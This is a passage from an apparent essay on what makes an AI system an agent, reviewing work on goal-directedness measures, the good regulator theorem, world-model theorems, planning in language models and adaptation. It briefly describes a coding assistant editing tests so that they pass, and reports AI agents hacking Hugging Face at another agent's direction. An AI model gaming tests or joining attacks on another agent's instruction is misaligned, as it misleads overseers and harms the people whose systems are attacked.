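Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, designed a measure to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities toward a given goal. If $R$ is how well a policy does at a task, the score is

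$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{actual}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}{\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{full use}}] - \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{random}}]}$$

where "full use" means the best that a system with the same abilities could do. Suppose the task is to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. If random towers average 15 cm, the model's towers average 16 cm, and it could have averaged 17 cm by making full use of its abilities, it scores 0.5. A weak model can score 1 by doing its best.

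The hard part is estimating what full use would achieve. Everitt and colleagues split each task into subtasks and test the model on each one. In the tower task, the blocks are 5 to 10 cm tall, and the model can measure any block any number of times, but each reading has a random error of about 10%. Averaging four readings halves the typical error. The researchers first ask the model only to estimate one block's height, and they record its error. They then simulate 10,000 attempts by a builder that makes errors of this size but always stacks the two blocks it estimates to be tallest.

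There were four main tasks:

- Information gathering: build the tallest tower from two blocks of unknown height.
- Cognitive effort: divide blocks of known height into two towers that are as equal as possible.
- Plan and execute: do the same, but also build the towers, while 20% of actions go wrong at random and irrelevant passages from Wikipedia sometimes appear.
- Combined: do all of this without knowing the heights in advance.

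Tests in March and April 2025 covered eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, with 30 runs of each task and subtask at each size (three, four and five blocks). Most models did not make full use of their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their small shortfall on information gathering and the combined task might have been due to chance.

The clearest failure was in measuring. Every model took significantly fewer readings per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run of the combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, remarked that it should probably take more measurements, and then built a poor pair of towers without doing so. Three of its five readings were above 10 cm, so they must have been too high. Models estimated heights reasonably well when that was their only task,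 so it could have done better.

The score also differed from performance. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a specified pair of towers, but it did no better than other models when it also had to plan them, so its goal-directedness was lower. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet didn't plan and build perfectly either, but they came close to what their abilities allowed. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks and, with some exceptions among the Gemini models, in a similar order on a separate test of how willing they were to rebuild a fallen tower. This suggests the score reflects something fairly stable about a model. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

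Long texts can make language models less accurate, which might have explained these results. To check, the researchers led the Gemini models through the subtasks one by one in a single long conversation. The models mostly did better than when they managed the whole task themselves, so text length was not the main cause.

These results bear on the difference between an agent and an aggregate of capabilities. A model that can measure, compare and stack, but doesn't measure carefully when the tower depends on it, has abilities that the goal only partly organises, which makes it a little like the toolbox. Testing each ability separately would miss this, just as it misses emergent capabilities, except that here the whole does worse than its parts would suggest.

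But the score has limits as a test of purpose. A ten-line program that measured every block a hundred times and stacked the two tallest would score about 1, yet it would fail Kenton and colleagues' test, as the thermostat does. A low score is ambiguous too, because the score covers only the goal in the instructions. Developers may have trained a model to finish quickly and keep its answers short, and a model with those goals has a reason to stop measuring. People also save effort on tasks that don't matter much to them.

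The experiments also used only one simple environment. They excluded reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because these models often made up the environment's replies. The method assumes that a model can recognize how the subtasks fit together and that it tries harder on short tasks than on long ones. The logs support the first assumption, though some tasks needed a hint. All eight models are now old, so their scores are weak evidence about current models.

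*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines behavioural tests with an examination of the model's internal representations. It compares an agent's actions with the best possible ones, then changes the environment and adds further goals. The agent's behaviour was robust when a change left the task equally difficult and when it had to achieve one goal to reach another. It did worse on harder tasks, and irrelevant cues that looked like goals affected its behaviour. In the older terms, this agent had considerable plasticity but incomplete persistence.

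The same study also used probes to look for information about the goal before and after the model reasoned. Probes are simple programs for reading particular information from a network's internal activity. They could help with the problem MacDermott and colleagues raised about goals nobody thought to measure. But as Levine notes, a probe can pick up information that the network never uses. To show that the network uses it, researchers have to change that part of the network's activity and see whether its behaviour changes.

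Long tasks also provide indirect evidence. Levine reports that by May 2026 the best AI systems could complete about half of software tasks that take a skilled person sixteen hours, up from tasks of a few seconds in 2019. This measures performance, so it mixes ability with purpose. Still, a system that neglected one part of its job whenever it was busy with another would be unlikely to finish such a long task. The slackness that Everitt and colleagues found has therefore probably decreased, at least in programming, although nobody can tell by how much from task lengths alone.

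### Given goals and new ones

In all these experiments, someone gave the system its goal. Some philosophers think a system must also be able to form its own goals. *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models* (van Lier and Muñoz-Gil, 2024) holds that every autonomous system pursues goals that a designer or evolution gave it, and reserves the word "purposive" for systems that develop new goals along the way. The five-part definition uses the word less strictly.

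Their examples come from animals. A capuchin monkey learns from its companions to get food by cracking things open with a stone, and may then try to crack open all kinds of objects it has never seen other monkeys open. Some octopuses learn that they catch more prey when they hunt with certain fish, and may then look for those fish before hunting. These goals depend on the individual animal's past, abilities and surroundings, and pursuing them changes all three. Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil don't think single-celled organisms meet this standard, because their responses seem to depend on their species and not on what each has learned. Fulda, by contrast, counts an amoeba hunting its prey as an agent.

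Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil concluded that the language models of the time were not yet agents. One of their examples was Coscientist, a system built around GPT-4 that could search the web, read manuals, write code and run chemical experiments. It planned its own steps, but after each experiment it kept only its main goals and the instructions for its tools. They were more impressed by a simulated town in which each character had a language model and a growing record of its experiences. One character, instructed to organise a Valentine's party, invited nine others, and some of those who accepted invited more. The guests had not planned to go to a party that day, and nobody outside the simulation told them to. They thought one could call these characters genuine agents within their simulation, but doubted that the design would work as well in the real world.

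The coding assistant now has most of what they found missing. Its memory file gives it a history, and it can write small programs to use as new tools. It is harder to tell whether the assistant forms new goals, because a new goal can look very much like a new means to an old one. For example, the octopus looks for fish because they help it catch prey, so finding fish may be just a step in its plan rather than a new goal.

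Animal psychologists can test whether a behavior is only a means to a reward by making the reward worthless. For example, they let a rat eat as much as it wants and then see whether it still presses the lever that delivers food. If it stops, pressing was only a means to get food, but if it continues, pressing may have become a habit. To show that an octopus had a new goal, one would need to see it keep looking for the fish after it had eaten, and find new ways to reach them when the usual route was blocked. Similarly, if the assistant adopts the sub-goal of making the tests pass and then edits the tests so that they do, pursuing the sub-goal has started to undermine the repair it was meant to serve.

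Goals can also come from other machines. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents took part in hacking Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. According to Levine, another AI agent, not a human, gave them this goal. The goal was new to the group as a whole, although each of these agents had been given it.

### What mathematical definitions of a goal leave unsolved

Levine compares two ways to write a goal in mathematics. In economics, it is a utility function. In active inference, it is a probability distribution $g$ that says which observations the agent would like to receive. As in Lee and colleagues' work on pooling, a logarithm turns the probabilities into utilities. If $x_t$ is what the agent observes at time $t$, the translation is

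$$u = \sum_t \log g(x_t)$$

The translation also works in reverse for any bounded utility function over observations. The recommended behaviour still differs between the two theories in some cases, because information also has value for its own sake in active inference.

But neither explains where goals come from. Both start with a fixed $u$ or $g$ and work out what the agent should do, so they describe the hungry octopus well but don't explain how it came to want the company of fish. Levine compares a thermostat, which pursues a temperature, with a chess program, which pursues checkmate many moves ahead, and a human, who chooses and revises goals over decades, and says there is no agreed definition of what increases from the thermostat to the human.

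Knowing how an AI agent was trained isn't enough to identify its goals either. Developers often train agents to maximise a numerical reward, but Levine points out that the finished agent often doesn't pursue that reward, especially in conditions unlike those of its training. It may have learned to pursue something else that coincided with the reward during training. A theory that predicted an agent's goals from its training would be a major advance, but nobody has one yet.

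The most basic problem is that behaviour depends on beliefs as well as goals. A mouse that runs left may like cheese and expect to find it on the left, or it may dislike cheese and expect it on the right. Without further assumptions, no amount of watching can settle which is true, because any behaviour fits many combinations of goals and beliefs. The problem can be serious in practice. If a delivery drone sets down a pizza in the middle of a motorway, it may be trying to cause an accident, or its map may show the customer's house there.

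## Anticipation and internal models of the future

To be anticipatory, a system must have a model of what will happen later and use it to choose what to do now. The drone that leaves a pizza on the motorway may be using a bad map, but even a good map would not be enough to make it anticipatory, because a map only shows where things are.

### Rosen's definition and a cold room

*Anticipatory Systems* (2012), written in 1979 by the theoretical biologist Robert Rosen, defines an anticipatory system as one that contains a predictive model, not necessarily a good one, of itself or its environment, and that changes its state in line with what the model predicts for a later time. Strictly speaking, a system anticipates if its present behaviour depends on the future, and scientists had always excluded such systems because a cause can't come after its effect. Yet organisms constantly prepare for things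 that haven't happened. Rosen proposed that predictions from their internal models control what they do. Because a prediction exists before the behaviour it affects, it can be a cause of that behaviour.

Imagine a room at 16 degrees that must reach 20 by seven o'clock. With the heating on, it warms by 2 degrees an hour. A predictive controller works out when to start:

$$t_{\text{start}} = t_{\text{due}} - \frac{T_{\text{target}} - T_{\text{now}}}{\text{rate}} = 7 - \frac{20 - 16}{2} = 5$$

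An anticipatory controller that has to warm a room by seven turns the heating on at five, and the room reaches the target temperature on time. A reactive controller compares the room's temperature with the current target. No target applies before seven, so it does nothing until then. At seven the room is 4 degrees too cold, so the controller turns the heating on, and the room reaches the target at nine. A more accurate thermometer wouldn't help, because the error the controller responds to doesn't exist until seven. The owner could set the target for five instead, but then she would be the one predicting how long the room takes to warm up.

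A timer that turns the heating on at five behaves like the predictive controller as long as the room always starts at 16 degrees. If the room is at 12 degrees one day, the predictive controller starts at three, while the timer still starts at five and the room reaches only 16 degrees by seven. The timer follows a fixed schedule, which looks like foresight only while conditions stay the same.

The predictive controller can fail too. If someone fits a weaker heater that warms the room by only 1 degree an hour, a controller that still assumes 2 will start at five and reach only 18. It is still anticipatory by Rosen's definition, because it acted on a prediction, even a false one. (If the controller corrected the rate itself, that would be adaptation.) This failure also suggests how to find a model inside a system. If an engineer changes the stored rate to 1, the starting time becomes correct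 for every temperature at once, whereas if the controller looked up its starting times in a list, she would have to correct each entry.

### Foresight that evolution supplied

Many organisms have something between a timer and a model. *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970) describes how a cow keeps its blood warm. If the blood cools, a centre in the cow's brain makes the muscles and liver produce more heat. But if icy air blows past the cow, the blood's temperature rises without falling first, because nerves in the skin detect the cold and the body responds before the blood cools. Conant and Ashby considered this a more advanced kind of regulation. A regulator that responds only to errors can never be perfect, because it does nothing until an error occurs.

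*Agency at the Interface* (Horibe and Suzuki, 2025) reports that the bacterium *E. coli* responds to a rise in temperature by suppressing genes for respiration, which prepares it for a loss of oxygen that hasn't happened yet. Warmth doesn't use up oxygen, but in the bacterium's usual surroundings, oxygen loss tends to follow warming. If this correlation reverses, a population can evolve a weaker link between warmth and the suppression of these genes. Horibe and Suzuki take this as evidence that the anticipation belongs to the bacterium's own organisation and not just to the physics of its parts.

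Rosen would probably have agreed, since he held that much biological behaviour relies on models, even at the level of molecules. But if its surroundings are reversed, an individual bacterium keeps preparing for the wrong thing, as the timer does. It has inherited a response to warmth, and it may contain no representation of future oxygen that could guide other decisions. To exclude timers, the anticipatory condition could reasonably require a prediction that the system can use in more than one way. The bacterium would then probably fail the condition, and the cow's reflex certainly would, although the cow may anticipate many other things.

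### What the good regulator theorem proves

People have often cited Conant and Ashby's "Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System" as proof that any system that succeeds at a goal must contain a model, and the title seems to imply this. If this were true, there would be no need to look for a model in a successful system.

What they proved is much more modest. A system is in some state $S$, the regulator gives a response $R$, and the two together determine an outcome $Z$. A regulator is optimal if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, which means that $Z$ has the lowest possible entropy. The theorem is that the simplest optimal regulator always gives the same response to the same state:

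$$R = h(S)$$

To prove this, suppose that in one state an optimal regulator sometimes gives a response that leads to outcome A and sometimes one that leads to a different outcome, B. It could make the outcome more predictable by shifting toward whichever of the two is more common overall, which contradicts the assumption that it is optimal. All its responses in that state must therefore lead to the same outcome, so it can always use the same one without making the outcome less predictable.

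Here, "model" means only the function $h$. The thermostat's two rules are such a function, and so is a rule that gives the same response to every state. The theorem assumes that the regulator observes the state perfectly. Conant and Ashby noted that some optimal regulators aren't models, and called these unnecessarily complex. A predictable outcome need not be good, since a broken heater that leaves the room at exactly 5 degrees every day achieves zero entropy. The theorem concerns only the response to a present state, so a regulator with a model in this sense might not anticipate anything.

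Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, objects that this definition of a model covers systems that don't use one, so the theorem isn't evidence that models are necessary. Utility functions have a similar problem, because a loose enough definition gives every system a goal.

### Wentworth's repair

Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, wrote that the original paper had perhaps the most misleading title and summary he had seen on a mathematics paper. He then looked for conditions under which a regulator really would have to build a model. In his version, the regulator receives data $X$ and stores a summary $M$. It acts only after receiving further data $Y$, which determines its task.

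Suppose someone hears a weather forecast at breakfast. If her only decision will be whether to carry an umbrella, she can forget the forecast and remember only whether to take one. But if a friend may later offer her bets on rain at any odds, she has to remember the probability itself. A 30% chance of rain and a 40% chance might both mean no umbrella, but only the 40% chance would justify a bet that is worth taking above 35%.

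Wentworth proved that this holds generally under four conditions. The regulator must decide optimally. Information must arrive at different times, so that the regulator has to store some of it. Storing information must carry a penalty, so that the regulator stores as little as it can. And the possible tasks must be varied enough that any two different probability distributions over the system's states call for different responses on at least one task. A regulator that treated two such distributions alike would therefore respond suboptimally on some task, and it has no reason to store anything that doesn't affect the probabilities. So $M$ must be equivalent to $P(S \mid X)$, the probability of each state of the system given the data.

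Here "model" has a meaning much closer to its usual one. If the later tasks concern tomorrow's weather, the model is a forecast. But real systems are rarely optimal and don't always economise on memory. The coding assistant's scaffold can keep the whole text of a session, so the assistant can return to the raw data instead of storing a summary. Wentworth's simpler, preliminary version of the theorem shows only that a regulator behaves as if it had first estimated the state. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* extends that version to outcomes that are partly random.

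### Models that an observer supplies

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) kept the claim that every good regulator has a model, but changed what having a model means. They proved that an observer can always interpret a successful regulator as having beliefs about its environment and updating them consistently.

The observer starts with the combinations of regulator state and environment state that count as good, and picks from them a set that the two systems never leave once they are in it. If the regulator is in state $x$, the observer ascribes to it the belief that the environment is in one of the states paired with $x$ in that set. Whatever happens next, the belief the observer ascribes to the regulator in its next state follows from the previous belief, perhaps with some information forgotten.

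Even a doorstop can be interpreted as having a model. It has only one state, so the belief attributed to it is always the same, roughly that everything is still as it should be. A detective who questions witnesses and rules out suspects also qualifies, but the detective's beliefs change with the evidence. Virgo and colleagues accept that the doorstop's model is trivial and that the observer has to choose the boundary, the goal and the interpretation.

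The theorem is therefore a mathematical version of the intentional stance, and it has the same gap. Horibe and Suzuki mention Braitenberg vehicles, very simple robots that can seem to pursue goals although they have no internal model. An observer can attribute beliefs about its surroundings to such a vehicle, but the vehicle doesn't meet the anticipatory condition because it doesn't use predictions.

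### General agents contain world models

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) gives the strongest result so far, which assumes that an agent is competent at many goals instead of successful at one. The paper is partly a response to Rodney Brooks's argument that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour needs no internal representation of it.

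*An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) observes that the term "world model" now covers video generators, learned simulators and much else. Richens and colleagues define it narrowly, as a set of estimates of $P_{ss'}(a)$, the probability that taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. A world model in this sense is a model of the effects of the agent's own actions.

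The assumed environment has a finite number of states, at least two actions, and transition probabilities that don't change over time. The agent can get from any state to any other and always knows what state it is in. Its goals are sequences of steps, such as reaching one state eventually and another immediately afterwards, or a choice between such sequences. The depth $n$ of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence. For every goal up to depth $n$, the agent's chance of success must be at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

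Someone who can give such an agent goals and watch its choices can work out the probabilities. Suppose a robot pushes a door that sticks and opens on only 30% of pushes. The experimenter tells the robot to step left or right, then push the door ten times. If its first step is to the left, the door must open at most $r$ times; if it is to the right, the door must open more than $r$ times. The experimenter repeats this for different values of $r$ and records only the first step.

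| $r$ | Chance of at most $r$ openings | Chance of more than $r$ | Best first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 | right |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | right |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | right |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | left |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | left |

An optimal robot switches from right to left at three. It would do this only if the door opens with a probability between about 0.26 and 0.36, so the experimenter can infer this range without seeing the door. More pushes would narrow the range. A less competent robot's choices give a less precise estimate. For example, a robot that only guarantees 60% of the best possible chance of success might already go left at two. Its chance there would be 0.38, which is about 62% of the 0.62 it would get by going right.

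In general, if $p$ is the true probability and $\hat p$ is the recovered one, the error satisfies

$$|\hat p - p| \le \sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For the sticky door, a perfect agent at depth 101 gives an error of at most 0.065. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as a perfect agent would reaches the same accuracy at a depth of about 1,000. Even a fairly unreliable agent must therefore carry accurate information if it can pursue long enough goals. Rare events are an exception. If an action goes wrong once in a thousand times, the same bound allows an error of about 0.0045, more than four times the probability itself, so a very capable agent may still not know about a rare accident.

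The theorem exempts agents that look only one step ahead, such as the thermostat, and Richens and colleagues prove that this exemption is necessary. An agent that wants the door open immediately only has to know whether pushing or pulling is more likely to work. If pulling never works, the agent will push whether pushing works 90% of the time or 2% of the time. No procedure can recover these probabilities from such an agent, because it doesn't need them to choose.

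A further experiment tested the method on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agent learned from records of random behaviour, and longer records let it handle deeper goals. It always failed completely at some goals, so it never met the theorem's assumption. The recovered model still had a low average error, which shrank roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, as the bound would suggest. This is encouraging, though the environment was very small.

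### What the theorem leaves open

Richens and colleagues note that their proof shows a world model is encoded in the agent's policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. For example, a device needs only a list of ten first steps to answer the ten questions about the door for values of $r$ from 0 to 9. The device predicts nothing, although anyone who reads the list can work out roughly how often the door opens.

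The number of possible goals grows too fast with depth for a list to handle them all. A physical system that deals with a huge variety of new goals must compress what it knows, and a model of how the world works is an excellent way to do so. This is a good reason to expect real anticipation in general agents, but the argument depends on limited memory, much like Wentworth's, and doesn't follow from the theorem alone.

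*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the original assumptions. The agent may choose at random, provided that $\delta$ is below one half. This limit is needed because an agent that tossed a coin for its first step would always get at least half the best possible chance of success, and its choices would reveal nothing. Cifuentes also shows that choices between two sequences are enough, which greatly reduces the number of goals an agent must be good at.

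The agent also no longer needs to see what state it is in, but it still has to know how the world works. Its goals refer to the true states and have no time limit, so the best policy is to choose the first step sensibly and then wander at random until the right things have happened. The robot has to know how often the door opens, but it may finish the task without finding out that it has. Cifuentes points out that an agent with goals about its own observations wouldn't need to know the hidden world, and that a penalty for slowness might make the result false.

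*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) questions the assumption that agents are competent across the board. It proves that for any suboptimal agent that chooses actions based only on the current state and goal, no fixed $\delta$ below 1 holds for goals of every depth. For example, if an agent does one step 99% as well as possible, and a goal requires that step a hundred times, its chance of success falls to about 37% of the best possible. Real agents are good at some things and bad at others, and success often depends on a single step, such as logging in to a website.

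They therefore consider one action and result at a time, using goals whose best chance of success depends only on that probability. The error is then at most

$$\frac{1}{2(n+1)(1-2\delta)} + \frac{\delta\,p(1-p)}{1-2\delta}$$

For the sticky door with $n = 10$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this is about 0.06, compared with 0.22 from the original bound. However, their main algorithm takes the true probability as an input and checks whether the agent's choices are consistent with it. It can certify what an agent knows about a door the tester already understands. This is useful before deployment, but less useful for finding out what an agent knows that people don't.

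*Inverting the Bellman Equation* (2026) instead examines numbers inside the agent. Many reinforcement learning programs are "model-free", meaning that nobody built a model of the environment into them. They learn Q-values, which estimate how much future reward each action will bring. The paper gives conditions under which one can recover the environment's dynamics from the Q-values of such programs, if they were built to pursue many goals. In experiments, this worked even with sets of goals that fell well short of the conditions. The result covers only agents that learn Q-values and can see the full state. Again, it shows that the agent contains information about the dynamics, but it doesn't show that the agent uses this information to look ahead.

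### Active inference

Active inference, introduced earlier as a possible theory of composite agents, makes prediction the basis of everything an agent does. A woman who expects to feel warm but enters a 16°C room can reduce her prediction error through perception, by concluding that the heating is off, or through action, by turning it on.

So far she has only reacted. She anticipates when her model also predicts what she will feel later and she acts on that prediction. *Active Inference and Human–Computer Interaction* (2024) stresses that such agents respond to predictions rather than immediate perceptions. It quotes a helpful description of this, in which the agent assumes that it has reached its goal and asks what it most probably did to get there, instead of asking how to reach it. For example, given that the room was at 20 degrees by seven, the agent infers that the heating most probably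 came on at five.

But describing a system such as a thermostat in these terms doesn't show that it has a model. Horibe and Suzuki note that one can describe even simple feedback systems as drawing inferences from a model that the observer supplies.

*Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) argues that language models are unusual active inference agents. Training adjusts a language model to reduce the error in its predictions of text, much as perception adjusts a brain's model. Kulveit and colleagues reject the common objection that a language model is passive, because its outputs affect the world. The outputs end up on web pages, become input to other software, give people plans that they carry out, and change how people think. Some of these effects then appear in text that later models learn from.

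Kulveit and colleagues think language models differ from animals mainly in having a looser feedback loop between their actions and what they observe. An animal sees at once what its movement did, whereas in 2023 developers trained a new generation of models perhaps once a year, and the effects of the previous generation formed a small part of the training data. The loop could tighten if developers trained new models on published outputs of old ones or on conversations with users, or if a model learned continuously while in use. Kulveit and colleagues expect that models would then learn to change the world to match their predictions, without anyone intending it.

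This argument is weakest where it moves from predicting the world to changing it. When a model learns from a fixed text, its prediction of the next word can't change that word, so training doesn't favour predictions that make the world more predictable. Training could favour them only if the model learned from text that its own earlier outputs had affected, and if successive versions were similar enough for one to benefit from what another did. Kulveit and colleagues state much the same conditions, and it is uncertain how far they hold.

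Within a single session, the coding assistant gets feedback within seconds by editing a file, running the tests and reading the result. A surprising result changes what the assistant does next, but it doesn't change the language model.

### Predicting text and predicting the effects of one's own acts

Anticipation, in the sense used here, requires a system to use its predictions to choose its actions, so a system can predict very well without anticipating. A weather service, for example, doesn't choose its actions based on its forecasts. Similarly, a language model that correctly predicts the next line of someone else's log has shown that it can predict, but it hasn't used the prediction to choose anything.

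The two kinds of prediction can even give opposite results. Suppose that recently repaired files get more bug reports than other files because programmers repair the files that have the most bugs. A model trained on many project histories would correctly predict more bug reports after the word "repaired". But treating this correlation as the effect of repairing a file would imply that leaving files unrepaired prevents bugs. To choose well, the model needs to predict what will happen if it makes the repair, which $P_{ss'}(a)$ represents.

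Writing text is a borderline case, because the model's prediction of the next word is also its action. When it predicts how a sentence it is writing will end, it predicts its own later behaviour, and it can choose earlier words that lead to that ending. Researchers have found good evidence that models do this.

### Planning inside language models

The best-known evidence comes from poetry. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. The first line ended in "grab it", and the model's second line ended in "rabbit". A model that improvised would write the second line word by word and look for a rhyme only when it reached the end. Instead, the researchers found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second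 line. (Features are patterns of internal activity that correspond to particular words or ideas.)

The "rabbit" feature's activity at the line break might have been only a by-product, so the researchers suppressed the feature. The model then wrote a different line that ended in "habit", which shows that the feature helped to determine the ending. When they inserted a feature for "green" instead, the model wrote a line that led quite naturally to "green", although "green" doesn't rhyme. This shows that the model can fit earlier words to a later target word. Neither intervention shows that the model imagined several complete lines and picked the best, and the plan extended over only a few words.

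Work from 2026 suggests that this kind of planning is common but limited. In *What's the Plan?*, Jim Maar and colleagues used a simpler method on many models. They added a direction to the model's internal activity at the end of a couplet's first line, and this changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it, even in models with about a billion parameters. This shows that small models can follow a plan they are given, but it is weaker evidence that they would have made one themselves.

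*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Michael Hanna and Emmanuel Ameisen, 2026) uses a stricter standard, under which an internal representation counts as a plan only if it causes a particular later word and also shapes the preceding text to fit that word. For example, a model that is about to write "accountant" must first write "an" rather than "a". In the Qwen-3 family, this ability increased with size, and the models that planned had features for the later word that caused them to choose "an". In rhyming couplets, models often identified a rhyme early, but even the larger ones seldom planned far ahead.

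These experiments show some anticipation in Rosen's sense, since a representation of something later controls what the model does now. But the model is representing its own output. Nothing happens in the outside world between the line break and the rhyme, so the model doesn't have to predict how anything will respond.

Before repairing a leap-year function, a coding assistant may write that the simple rule "divisible by four" would make the test for 1900 fail, and then choose a longer rule. An experimenter could change that sentence to predict success and see whether the assistant chooses the simple rule. If it does, the written prediction can guide its choice. If it still chooses the longer rule, it may have made the correct prediction again internally, or it may have learned that programmers write the longer rule. To distinguish these explanations, the experimenter would have to find the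 predicted test result inside the network and change it there.

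## Adaptation and self-modification

A system can anticipate without learning. If its owner installs a weaker heater, a heating controller that uses a fixed estimate that the room warms by 2 degrees an hour will still start at five every morning and reach only 18 degrees. The adaptive condition requires a system to change its own rules of behaviour in response to experience. Applying it means deciding which changes count as rule changes and whether the system itself made them.

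### Five things that can change

A more elaborate controller could change in five ways, each deeper than the one before:

- Outputs: it turns the heating on at five and off at seven.
- Internal state: it records that the room is at 16 degrees, and overwrites the record a minute later.
- Policy: after a cold morning it lowers its estimate of how fast the room warms, so it starts earlier on every cold morning from then on.
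- Learning rule: it changes how far a single morning can move that estimate.
- Goals: it stops aiming for 20 degrees and aims for 18.

Suppose the controller moves its estimate $r$ part of the way toward the rate it has just observed:

$$r_{\text{new}} = r_{\text{old}} + \eta\,(r_{\text{observed}} - r_{\text{old}})$$

If the true rate is 1 degree an hour and $\eta$ is one half, the estimate falls from 2 to 1.5, then 1.25, then 1.125. The temperature at seven is 18 degrees on the first morning, then 18.7, 19.2 and 19.6 on the next three. If someone often leaves a window open, one morning is weak evidence and a smaller $\eta$ works better. A controller that reduced $\eta$ when it detected its estimate swinging back and forth would be changing its learning rule.

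The line between state and policy is less clear than the list suggests. The estimated rate is a number in memory, like the recorded temperature, and the program that updates it never changes. If a policy is a rule that maps everything a system has observed to its next action, the controller never changes its policy, and neither does any other system with a fixed learning rule. To be useful, "policy" has to mean a rule that maps the present situation to an action. A system's policy has then changed if the system would now respond differently to the same situation and the difference outlasts the task. By this test, updating the estimated rate changes the policy, while updating the recorded temperature does not, though there is no sharp cutoff for how long the difference must last.

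### Ashby's homeostat

Ross Ashby, the British psychiatrist who later proved the good regulator theorem with Conant, built a machine in 1948 that shows the step from regulating to reorganising. His homeostat had four units, each with a pivoted magnet whose position controlled the currents that pushed the other magnets. Under some settings of the connections, the magnets returned to the middle after a nudge, which is ordinary negative feedback. Under others, they moved further from the middle after a nudge until they reached their limits.

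When a magnet went past its limits, a switch in that unit stepped to another of 25 positions, each with connection strengths taken from a table of random numbers. It kept stepping every few seconds until the magnet was back within its limits. The four switches together allowed $25^4 = 390{,}625$ settings. Ashby could reverse a connection, so that a current that had corrected a disturbance now amplified it, and the machine would step through settings until it was stable again.

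A thermostat has only the fast loop. If it were wired to an air conditioner by mistake, it would keep cooling a cold room. A homeostat in the same position would start trying other connections. Each new setting is a new rule for how its magnets respond, so the homeostat changes its policy. But it doesn't change its learning rule, which is to step the switch whenever a magnet is out of bounds, or the bounds, which Ashby chose.

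It also had no memory of past solutions, so it had to search again if an old problem came back. Blind search works only for small machines, since a hundred such units would have $25^{100}$ settings. Ashby concluded that large adaptive systems need parts that can settle more or less separately, so that one part keeps its solution while others go on searching. This is a good argument that adaptive agents will tend to be composite, but it doesn't belong in a definition, and neither does the argument that AIXI doesn't scale.

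### Which change the definition needs

The five-part definition draws its line at policy. Other choices would give quite different classes of agent:

| Required change | Example that qualifies | Example that doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | a thermostat | a stone |
| Internal state | a turnstile that counts visitors | a thermostat |
| Policy | the homeostat, a rat learning a maze | a finished chess program |
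| Learning rule | a student who learns how to study | the homeostat |
| Goals | a person who gives up one ambition for another | AIXI, however much it learns |

The first two requirements exclude hardly anything. The last would be strange, because keeping to one goal through every disturbance is a mark of purpose, and a definition shouldn't penalise it. If there has to be a line, policy is the most sensible place for it. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* draws no such line and treats learning and adaptation as one of five dimensions along which agents differ once they meet its minimum requirements. That seems better for predicting what a system will do in an afternoon, since a system with fixed rules can do a lot in that time, but whether it can learn matters much more over several years.

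### Language models with fixed weights

Developers normally stop adjusting a language model's weights (the numbers set during training) before they release it. Every user then gets the same function from text to probabilities, however long they use it. Yet a coding assistant built on such a model still seems to learn.

Within a session, the assistant learns from the text it receives. If the human points out that the project writes the day before the month, the assistant will do so for the rest of the session. Without a saved note, the correction is lost when the session ends, so it is closer to the recorded temperature than to the estimated rate. If the assistant responds to the experience by adding a line to its memory file, that line changes how it handles dates in every later session. The assistant as a whole has then changed its policy, although the language model inside it has only received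 a different input. The result of Kenton and colleagues' causal test also depends on where one draws the system's boundary.

In July 2026, *The Epoch Brief*, published by Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, introduced a test in which models play a complicated board game repeatedly. Models at that time struggled to learn from experience. Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* reports that Fable 5.2 and two Gemini 4 models have since got much better at the game within ten attempts, which no earlier model had done. Their weights presumably stayed the same throughout, so fixed weights are no longer a good reason to say that a system can't adapt.

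The assistant might also write itself a new tool. In *Dalek*, Xie (2026) points out that whether such code becomes part of the agent, survives a restart or passes to a copy usually depends on the file system, the program that loads the agent or a human operator, not on the agent itself. Xie would call a machine self-improving only if it contains the rules for building its successor and can revise them and pass them on. The machine keeps its current rules fixed while it builds the successor and puts the revised rules into the successor, which avoids the circularity of rebuilding the rules it is using.

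Requiring all of this for adaptation would be too strict, because a rat can't revise the rules by which its brain learns. But the same idea helps distinguish training from a rat's learning. An experimenter may choose a rat's maze and rewards, but the rat's own brain does the updating. When engineers train a language model, they choose the data and the learning rule, and their software computes and applies every change to the weights, so the model doesn't change itself. The model together with the training software is adaptive, and how much of that software the model controls is an empirical question.

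### Models that write their own training data

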